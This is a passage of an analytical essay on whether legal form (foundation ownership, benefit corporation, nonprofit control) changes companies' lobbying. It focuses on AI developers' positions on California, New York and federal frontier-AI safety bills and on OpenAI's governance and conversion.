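If 6.3% of all US corporate giving in 2014 was political, the total would be about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times annual PAC contributions. The calculation assumes that PAC contributions are entirely political and that a committee seat makes both kinds of spending more useful in the same proportion. If the seat increased the usefulness of PAC contributions twice as much as that of charitable giving, the estimate would double to 12.6%. The total is therefore rough, but there is stronger evidence that some of the giving is political.

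Besides money, shared directors can link companies to charities. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Ahn, Houston and Kim, 2020) examined this link in a main sample of 843 charities that lobbied and 3,844 listed companies from 1999 to 2017. A charity that shared a director with a company spent about 10% more on lobbying about the topics that the company's industry lobbied on most. The published version puts the increase at 12–14%, according to INFORMS's *New Study Reveals Corporate Directors on Charity Boards Drive Pro-Corporate Lobbying* (2025).

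Charities and directors with similar politics might choose each other, so the researchers also looked at what happened when a director left. In the 2020 draft, lobbying on the company's topics fell by 12% after the link ended. It fell by 22% if the director left both boards, but did not change significantly if the director left only one. Sharing a director with the company does not easily explain this difference by itself, and the researchers suggest that a director who stays with the charity keeps helping it raise money.

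The draft measured the topics charities lobbied on, which doesn't show whether they agreed with the companies. The published study also matched positions on particular bills and found that the charities' positions moved towards the companies' interests. The effect is limited to a minority of charities, since about four-fifths of those that shared directors with companies reported no lobbying. The sums were also modest, averaging roughly $23,000 a year for each connected company by the study's measure.

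A foundation that controls a company is more independent than the charities in these studies, but it has a strong interest in the company's profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives away more than $1 billion a year, much of it to medical researchers, and Novo Nordisk's dividends and share price help determine how much the foundation can give. Nobody appears to have tested whether its grant recipients support the company's positions, though a researcher could use the *Hall of Mirrors* method to do so. The same question applies to the OpenAI Foundation, which controls an AI developer and also makes grants.

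### Whether patience carries over into politics

Patience could change a company's position on some safety rules. Suppose a rule costs a company 100 now and saves it 8 a year for ever, perhaps by preventing lawsuits. If its owners discount future profits at 10% a year, the savings are worth 8 / 0.10 = 80, so P = −20 and the company opposes the rule unless it cares enough about the public benefit. At 5%, the savings are worth 160, so P = +60 and the company supports it. But if the savings went entirely to the public, P would be −100 at either rate, because patience makes an owner value its own future returns more without making it care more about other people's.

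Novo Nordisk's request to ban copies of semaglutide doesn't test even this limited effect, because the company would have profited from the ban almost at once. Bosch's resistance to a ban on combustion engines is slight evidence against the effect, since a very patient owner should find it easier to accept a change that takes decades. But Bosch may have believed that the ban was bad policy. Foundation ownership probably makes companies more patient with investments, but there is no good evidence that it makes them support costly safety rules.

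Foundation owners' patience also has limits. Novo Nordisk removed its chief executive in 2025 after it lost ground to Eli Lilly and its share price fell. That autumn the foundation pushed for faster changes to the board, and the chair and six other directors left. In September 2025, Novo Nordisk announced 9,000 job cuts and Bosch announced 13,000.

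## AI developers with different legal forms on the same bills

AI developers can be compared more closely than drug companies or car-parts makers, because firms with different legal forms sell similar products and have lobbied on the same bills since 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are conventional corporations. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust that elects directors. Elon Musk's xAI gave up benefit-corporation status a few months before legislators voted on the first major bill, so its case is a small test of whether legal form matters.

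### What the bills would require

Most of these bills cover frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. A model currently counts as frontier only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.

California's SB 1047 was the strictest of the state bills. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, install a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

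SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Developers choose their own safety standards but must follow what they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

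Legislators had weakened SB 53 to reduce opposition. Among other changes, they dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to bring its terms closer to SB 53's, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

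Congress, meanwhile, considered preemption, which means using federal law to remove the states' power to make or enforce their own rules on AI. A 2025 proposal would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The moratorium would have blocked safety rules without replacing them, so a company that opposed it was siding with regulation.

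The federal FRONTIER Act combines safety rules with narrower preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The table follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers listed above it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
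| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

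Most violations could each cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order or up to 90 days under a final order, which could be renewed. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as targets of this restriction.

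LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. There has been no public sign of progress on the FRONTIER Act since.

### The developers' own positions

The table gives each company's position on the measures where enough companies took sides to compare. A dash means the company has no known public position of its own.

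| Developer | Legal form at the time | SB 1047 | SB 53, before it passed | 2025 push to preempt state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Conventional | Opposed unless amended | — | For |
| Meta | Conventional | Registered "concerns" | — | For |
| Microsoft | Conventional | Critical letter | — | For, through lobbyists |
| Amazon | Conventional | — | — | For, through lobbyists |
| xAI | Conventional (benefit corporation until May 2024) | Musk personally in favour | — | — |
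| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | Opposed | Critical letter | For |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | Supported if amended, then cautiously favourable | Supported | Against |

OpenAI took much the same side on SB 1047 as the conventional corporations Meta and Microsoft. Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, and OpenAI called it a threat to the industry's growth, according to *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. In an article on the companies' opposition, The Markup (2024) reported that Microsoft also sent legislators a long letter.

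The evidence on preemption varies more in strength from company to company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, records that Meta and OpenAI supported preemption and that Google warned against state rules. The institute is not neutral, since California officially lists it as a supporter of SB 53, but Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) also names all three companies as pushing to block state regulation. The evidence for Microsoft's and Amazon's positions deserves less weight because it comes from a press report about lobbyists acting for them.

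Most conventional corporations let their trade associations argue against the state bills.

| Measure | Associations' position | Developers among their members |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California Chamber of Commerce and allied groups opposed | Varies by group |
| SB 53 | Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed; three others opposed unless amended | Google and Amazon in Chamber of Progress; Google, Amazon and Meta in the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) |
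| RAISE Act, original version | CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance opposed | Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in Tech:NYC |
| 2025 preemption | CCIA, TechNet and INCOMPAS in favour | Google, Amazon and Meta in CCIA |

The associations were often harsher than their members. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that SB 1047 was "fundamentally flawed" and that no amount of fine-tuning could fix it, while Google's registered position left room for amendments. On SB 53, the Senate committee's list of 9 September 2025 has eight opponents, all business associations, and no AI developer on either side. Anthropic had endorsed the bill a day earlier, apparently too late for the list. The Assembly committee listed Anthropic as a supporter two days later, and warned that some groups might not have updated their positions since the latest amendments.

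A researcher who used only the official lists would therefore conclude that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no view on SB 53. The companies may have disagreed with their associations, as some nonprofit nursing homes may have disagreed with LeadingAge. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after it passed. But a company that wanted to oppose the bill without looking careless about catastrophes would also have let an association oppose it instead.

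No large developer of any legal form appears to have supported the original RAISE Act. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised it in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the milder version that Hochul signed. This is slight evidence that a bill's strictness affects developers' positions more than their legal form does, although Anthropic could have criticised the original because its leaders thought it was badly written.

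Developers have taken fewer clear positions on the 2026 bills. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules but did not endorse the act by name (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker.

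The contrast is sharper in Massachusetts, where a state Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with the other two companies over the proposal. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, so the dispute may have been about how often or how closely evaluators would assess the risks. Either way, OpenAI, which is under nonprofit control, was reported on the same side as Google, a conventional company, and against Anthropic, a PBC.

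Companies' decisions on whether to sign Europe's voluntary code for general-purpose AI did not follow legal form either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing was easier to justify commercially than backing a new law, because the code gave companies a recognised way to comply with a European law that already bound them.

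### xAI after it dropped benefit-corporation status

xAI did give up benefit-corporation status before Musk endorsed SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute traces the changes through the company's Nevada filings. xAI incorporated in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended that status in May 2024.

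On 26 August 2024, Musk wrote on social media that California should probably pass SB 1047. He called this "a tough call" that would upset some people and cited the risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). The bill was still awaiting its final votes, so his endorsement was more informative than one for a bill that was certain to fail.

Musk, xAI's owner, made his clearest statement in favour of a strict bill, SB 1047, after xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status. The legislature had been considering the bill since February, when xAI was still a benefit corporation, but Musk had apparently said nothing public about it before that statement. This is the opposite of what we would expect if benefit-corporation status made companies friendlier to safety rules.

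But this is weak evidence. Musk may have spoken in August only because the vote was close. He was also speaking for himself, and xAI did not register a position. He had called for AI regulation for many years, which suggests that his views mattered more than xAI's charter. He may also have had a commercial motive, because a law that slowed the release of new models could have helped xAI catch up with OpenAI and Google, though xAI was building models large enough to fall under the same law.

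The episode also suggests that outsiders paid little attention to xAI's legal form. According to the institute, the company was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. That month Fortune (2025) listed it among AI companies that had chosen to become public benefit corporations. A charter can put little pressure on a company's lobbying if the press, a court and the company's opponents can all be wrong about its terms.

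SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now owns xAI, so xAI's own charter matters even less than it did.

### How much seven companies can show

Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks like a point in favour of unusual legal forms until one works out how easily it could happen by chance. Two of the seven developers in the table, OpenAI and Anthropic, had unusual forms. If one of the seven was going to support the bill and form made no difference, the chance that the supporter would be OpenAI or Anthropic was

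2 / 7 = 29%

The same calculation applies to the moratorium, which only Anthropic opposed. Without xAI, which has no known position on it, the chance rises to 2 in 6, or one in three.

On SB 1047 there were two favourable developers if Musk's endorsement counts as xAI's. There are 21 ways to pick two companies out of seven, and ten of them include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The chance that at least one of the two supporters would have an unusual form was therefore

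1 − 10 / 21 = 52%

The three results are not independent, because Anthropic was the supporter with an unusual legal form each time. Once its leaders had decided that they favoured some regulation of frontier AI, their later positions mainly showed that they were consistent. Multiplying the results would therefore be misleading, even though the product (0.52 × 0.29 × 0.29, or about 4%) would pass the usual test for statistical significance.

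A single bill can provide only weak statistical evidence when there are seven companies, two of them with unusual legal forms. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been the only ones to support SB 53, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and no other result could have been stronger evidence.

Another way to weigh the evidence is to ask how much better one explanation predicts it. Suppose that an unusual form raised a developer's chance of supporting a bill from 10% to 50%. These numbers are invented and make a generous assumption about the effect of form. The pattern on SB 53, with Anthropic in favour and the other six not, would then have a probability of

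0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 14.8%

If form made no difference and each company had a one-in-seven chance of supporting the bill, the probability of this pattern would be (1/7) × (6/7)⁶ = 5.7%. The pattern is 2.6 times as likely if form matters, which would raise someone's confidence that it does from 50% to about 72%, assuming these are the only two possibilities. For SB 1047, counting Musk's endorsement, the two probabilities are 1.6% and 1.5%, so that bill gives almost no reason to prefer either explanation.

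Neither calculation accounts for the selection effect that arises because Anthropic's founders chose its unusual legal form. Including more companies would reduce the role of luck but not the selection effect.

### Lobbying budgets and election money

Developers with unusual legal forms also lobby the federal government. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that they had spent $1.6 million and $1 million in the first quarter, both records at the time. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

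The conventional companies still spend more on lobbying, though they also lobby on many other subjects. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon spent $4.4 million, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic has reached roughly Microsoft's level of spending, though its business is far narrower.

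These totals don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, spent more than OpenAI, which criticised it. Much of the money also had little to do with safety rules. Both companies reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, and Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls as well as safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

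Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The total includes payments from companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

Election spending is larger and harder to divide by company. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such spending, counts more than $180 million in donations to industry-linked super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The total includes money from developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and personal donations from people such as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, and the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

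Meta and Anthropic are the clearest cases of companies putting corporate money into political groups. In 2025 Meta set up two super PACs and promised each tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter rules, announced more than $100 million in backing in 2025, with Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman among its main supporters. Brockman gave his own money, so his contribution shouldn't be counted as OpenAI's. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have set up their own AI super PACs.

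The distinction matters because a company's legal form governs only the company's money. OpenAI's nonprofit board could stop the company from funding a super PAC, but it can't control how an executive spends personal money, even if that money came from OpenAI shares. Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 and Brockman's donations should be treated alike. If both count as their companies' positions, xAI, a conventional corporation, would be on the side of regulation, and OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, would be against it. If neither counts, xAI has no position on SB 1047.

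### The argument from the cost of frontier AI

Perhaps legal form makes little difference because frontier AI is so expensive. Developers need billions of dollars for chips, data centres and staff before they know whether a model will sell, and investors will provide the money only if they expect a good return. A strict safety rule could delay products or expose a developer to penalties, so the developer must oppose it or lose its investors to competitors that will. On this view, any developer that stays at the frontier ends up lobbying like a profit maximiser, regardless of its charter.

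The sums involved make the argument plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center. A rule that lowered the value of either company by 1% would cost its shareholders about $10 billion. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $8 million a year on lobbying. Shareholders therefore have a strong incentive to care what the lobbyists ask for.

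There is also some evidence that the need for capital affects a company's choice of legal form. OpenAI said that its 2024 plan to end nonprofit control was necessary to secure more investment. Fortune reported that after OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company". xAI gave up benefit-corporation status the same month it announced a $6 billion funding round, though the timing alone doesn't prove that investors asked for the change. But OpenAI kept raising money with its nonprofit still in control, so investors were willing to fund a company without a normal corporate structure.

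The table is evidence against the argument as an explanation of lobbying. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could pay for much of their AI development from the profits of other businesses, while xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic depended heavily on outside investors. If the need for outside capital drove opposition to safety rules, the second group should have opposed them more, but every favourable position in the table came from that group.

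A defender of the argument could reply that only OpenAI and Anthropic can test it, because the four large companies are profit maximisers anyway. Of those two, OpenAI lobbied roughly as the argument predicts in 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic backed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium while raising very large sums. The need for capital therefore does not force every developer to take the same position on every bill.

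SB 53 was easy to support, however, because it cost developers little. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The bill's sponsors argued that it required little beyond what companies already did voluntarily. In the first section's model, P was close to zero and may have been positive for a company that markets itself as careful. Investors had little reason to object, so Anthropic's support doesn't show that a developer can take a costly position and keep its funding.

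The FRONTIER Act could cost far more. Suppose that a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and earns half of it from its newest model. If the government suspended that model for 90 days and customers did not switch to an older one, the developer would lose

$20 billion × 0.5 × 90 / 365 = $2.5 billion

The developer would bear that loss only if the government acted. If it put the chance of a suspension at 1% a year, the expected loss would be $25 million a year, which is small for a company of that size. The act would also spare it from following different rules in each state, and would make Commerce's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company interested only in profit might therefore support the act, and endorsements would be weaker evidence of a public-spirited motive than the act's penalties suggest.

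A strict state bill, such as SB 1047 or perhaps the Massachusetts proposal, would be a better test because it would add costs without removing other states' rules. The argument from capital needs predicts that support will disappear as a bill's expected cost rises, even among developers that backed disclosure. The limited evidence fits this fairly well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, wrote only a cautious letter about SB 1047 and criticised the original RAISE Act. Its reported split with OpenAI and Google over the Massachusetts proposal may be the best evidence against the argument, if Anthropic was the one asking for more frequent outside evaluation and would also have had to pay for it.

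## OpenAI under nonprofit control and after its conversion

Comparing OpenAI's lobbying before and after its conversion reduces the selection effect. The company changed form in October 2025, after at least three years of lobbying on safety rules, and kept the same chief executive, Sam Altman.

### How the nonprofit controlled the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations could not pay for enough computing power, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors.

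The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and most of the board's members held no equity. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, which put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". This priority applied to every decision, including what to lobby for, and was broader than any in a benefit corporation's charter.

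OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn. Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the cap applied. Weiss doubts that caps restrain an investor like Microsoft, which can also profit from early access to the technology and from selling computing power.

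### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what followed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit the same day. Three days later Microsoft announced it would hire both men, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

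Legal scholars mostly think the board lost because its opponents could take away what OpenAI needed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter that coined "superstakeholders", starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their theory, listed companies gradually drop their social commitments because a bidder who promises higher profits can buy out the shareholders. OpenAI had no shareholders who could be bought out this way, but it had given a share of future profits to the people and companies it could not operate without.

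Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares when the board acted, and outside buyers began to pull out. The sale went ahead in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation a year earlier. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power, and Altman had said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

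Weiss adds that even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise collapse, since it could then no longer carry out its mission. They also know less about the technology than the executives they supervise, so they may make bad decisions despite good motives.

These accounts are partly guesswork, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter admits. The employees' letter called the board incompetent, and the board had explained very little, so loyalty and confusion may have mattered as much as money. The board also probably had more power over lobbying than the crisis suggests. Hundreds of engineers might resign over the removal of a popular chief executive, but they would be unlikely to resign over a letter to a state senator, so the directors could have ordered a different position on a bill at much less risk.

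### The conversion and the attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and end the nonprofit's control of it. Weiss cites a report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. Former employees and outside experts objected, and Elon Musk, an early funder who by then owned a competitor, went to court. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charities' duties, reviewed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed a revised conversion on 28 October.

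The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the conversion closed, the foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The conversion removed the profit caps, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

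Shareholders gained a limited power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics who had campaigned against the original plan, removal takes a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the directors can be removed in any twelve months. If votes matched the stakes at the closing, Microsoft would need support from holders of about 40 of the other 47 percentage points to remove a director without the Foundation's support. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

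The overlap between the two boards is probably the more serious weakness. Seven of the eight Foundation directors on OpenAI's list also sat on the company's board after the conversion, though one of the seven was due to leave it within a year. Directors who sit on both boards answer to shareholders in their company role, and in their Foundation role they have to supervise themselves on behalf of humanity.

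The conversion also gave the Foundation more to lose from regulation. News reports had put its earlier stake at about 2%, plus any profits above the caps. At OpenAI's 2025 valuation of $500 billion, a rule that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost a 2% owner $100 million and a 26% owner $1.3 billion. The Foundation could sincerely argue that opposing such a rule protects money for medical research.

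In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained a long list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.
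- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

None of the conditions mentions lobbying, political spending or trade associations, and the memorandum states that it contains all the terms, which rules out side agreements. The commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) don't mention these subjects either.

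A lawyer could still argue that the mission-only duty covers lobbying on a safety bill. The duty applies to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", which might include a law on how OpenAI tests its models. But the committee's job is to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, and the critics at Not For Private Gain, who favor the broad reading, regret that the duty does not explicitly extend to lobbying. Even if it did, directors who opposed a bill could say they were serving the mission.

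The conversion weakened the mission's legal position in lobbying decisions, although OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Under the old agreement, the mission took priority over profit on all issues. Now it does so only on safety and security issues, and on other issues the directors balance the two, as at any PBC.

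### Lobbying under full nonprofit control

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI was already asking for lighter regulation in a seven-page paper it sent to European officials about the draft AI Act, which set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its language model, according to eDiscovery Today (2023). Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on whoever applies a general model to a risky task.

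PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* reports that the argument succeeded. It also includes OpenAI's response that policymakers had asked for its views and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) contrasted OpenAI's paper with the company's public calls for stronger rules. In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could withdraw the licences. The two positions can be consistent, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems Altman wanted to license. A licence would also have been easier for OpenAI to obtain than for a smaller competitor, so the proposal did not clearly go against OpenAI's interests.

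The best primary document is OpenAI's (2024) letter of 21 August 2024 to Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 1047. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, opened with OpenAI's founding goal of creating safe AGI for all of humanity. Kwon supported the bill's focus on safe development but opposed the bill itself, mainly because frontier AI affects national security. Kwon argued that federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

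Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement to state agencies and to a new state board. But he did not argue that any of the bill's safety requirements was unworkable.

In his letter, Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported instead. He described one as backing the federal AI Safety Institute, one as widening access to research resources and one as funding AI education. None of the three bills would have required developers to test a model or submit to an audit. Kwon also relied on President Biden's executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments to the White House.

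President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules, proposing that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing be protected from state laws on frontier-model security. If OpenAI had opposed state rules because federal safeguards were already in place, the revocation should have made it more open to state rules.

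The submission also described the mission as making sure that AI "benefits everyone" as it advances, by helping people solve hard problems. Not For Private Gain objects that this mission would hardly distinguish OpenAI from a conventional AI company. Almost any useful product could fulfil it, and a rule that delayed a product would seem to work against it.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom while the legislature was considering SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so the proposal would have spared it nearly all of the bill's extra cost.

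### Whether these positions served the mission

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it lobbied for its mission throughout. Its 2018 charter says it must be at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". If OpenAI's leaders believe that AGI is coming anyway and that they will handle it more carefully than their competitors, a law that slows OpenAI down could, in their view, make the world less safe. In the first section's model, they would put B, the public benefit, below zero.

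The argument about federal expertise is also sound, within limits, because California has no intelligence agencies and little access to classified research on weapons. People with no shares in OpenAI agreed with its conclusion, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two California Democrats in Congress who opposed SB 1047.

However, Microsoft and Google made the same argument in Brussels without OpenAI's mission, so the mission isn't needed to explain it. OpenAI also tended to estimate a low public benefit for whichever binding rule was closest to passing. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised OpenAI's SB 1047 letter, pointing out that Altman had called for regulation until a real bill arrived. Both had joined OpenAI because of its mission, so the mission's wording did not settle which side the company should take, and its leaders decided.

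### Subpoenas to advocacy groups

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including opponents in the SB 53 debate, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for the bill. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home, and that it asked for private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena.

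Kwon explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the conversion. Several groups began opposing the conversion after Musk sued, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding them. A company sued by a competitor has a fair interest in that question. Encode denied receiving money from Musk.

However, a question about funding does not require messages about a state bill. Answering a subpoena can take a small organisation's staff weeks and expose its allies, so the demands made it harder to lobby against OpenAI, whatever their purpose. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". This happened while OpenAI was still legally required to put its mission ahead of profit. Calvin and two lawyers from another subpoenaed group are among the people behind Not For Private Gain, so they had a personal reason to judge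 OpenAI harshly.

### Positions since the conversion

OpenAI has been somewhat more supportive of binding rules since October 2025, though not consistently. In December 2025 it welcomed New York's RAISE Act after legislators agreed to soften it. In April 2026 it supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI gave up little by supporting that bill, since it offered developers legal protection in exchange for disclosure.

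In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company supported independent audits in Massachusetts. Of OpenAI's positions on record, this comes closest to going against its commercial interests, because audits take time and might delay a release. But OpenAI reportedly sided with Google in the dispute over that proposal, and the mandatory national rules Lehane called for could save it money if they replaced stricter state laws.

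### Leading the Future and executives' own money

The super PAC Leading the Future is clearly linked to OpenAI through its main donors, Brockman and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Transformer lists among OpenAI's shareholders. These links don't make it OpenAI's super PAC, since a shareholder's political spending is separate from the company's.

The group's activities can still conflict with the company's stated position. In November 2025 the group named Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target in a congressional race. A month later OpenAI welcomed the amended act. Voters might reasonably wonder what OpenAI wanted, but the company's charter could not have made the group's activities match its stated position.

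A mission lock doesn't cover money the company has already paid its executives. OpenAI's board would struggle to restrict how they spend that money on politics, because California law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. The attorneys general could have limited the company's political spending, but a condition restricting Brockman's private donations would probably have violated his constitutional right to free speech.

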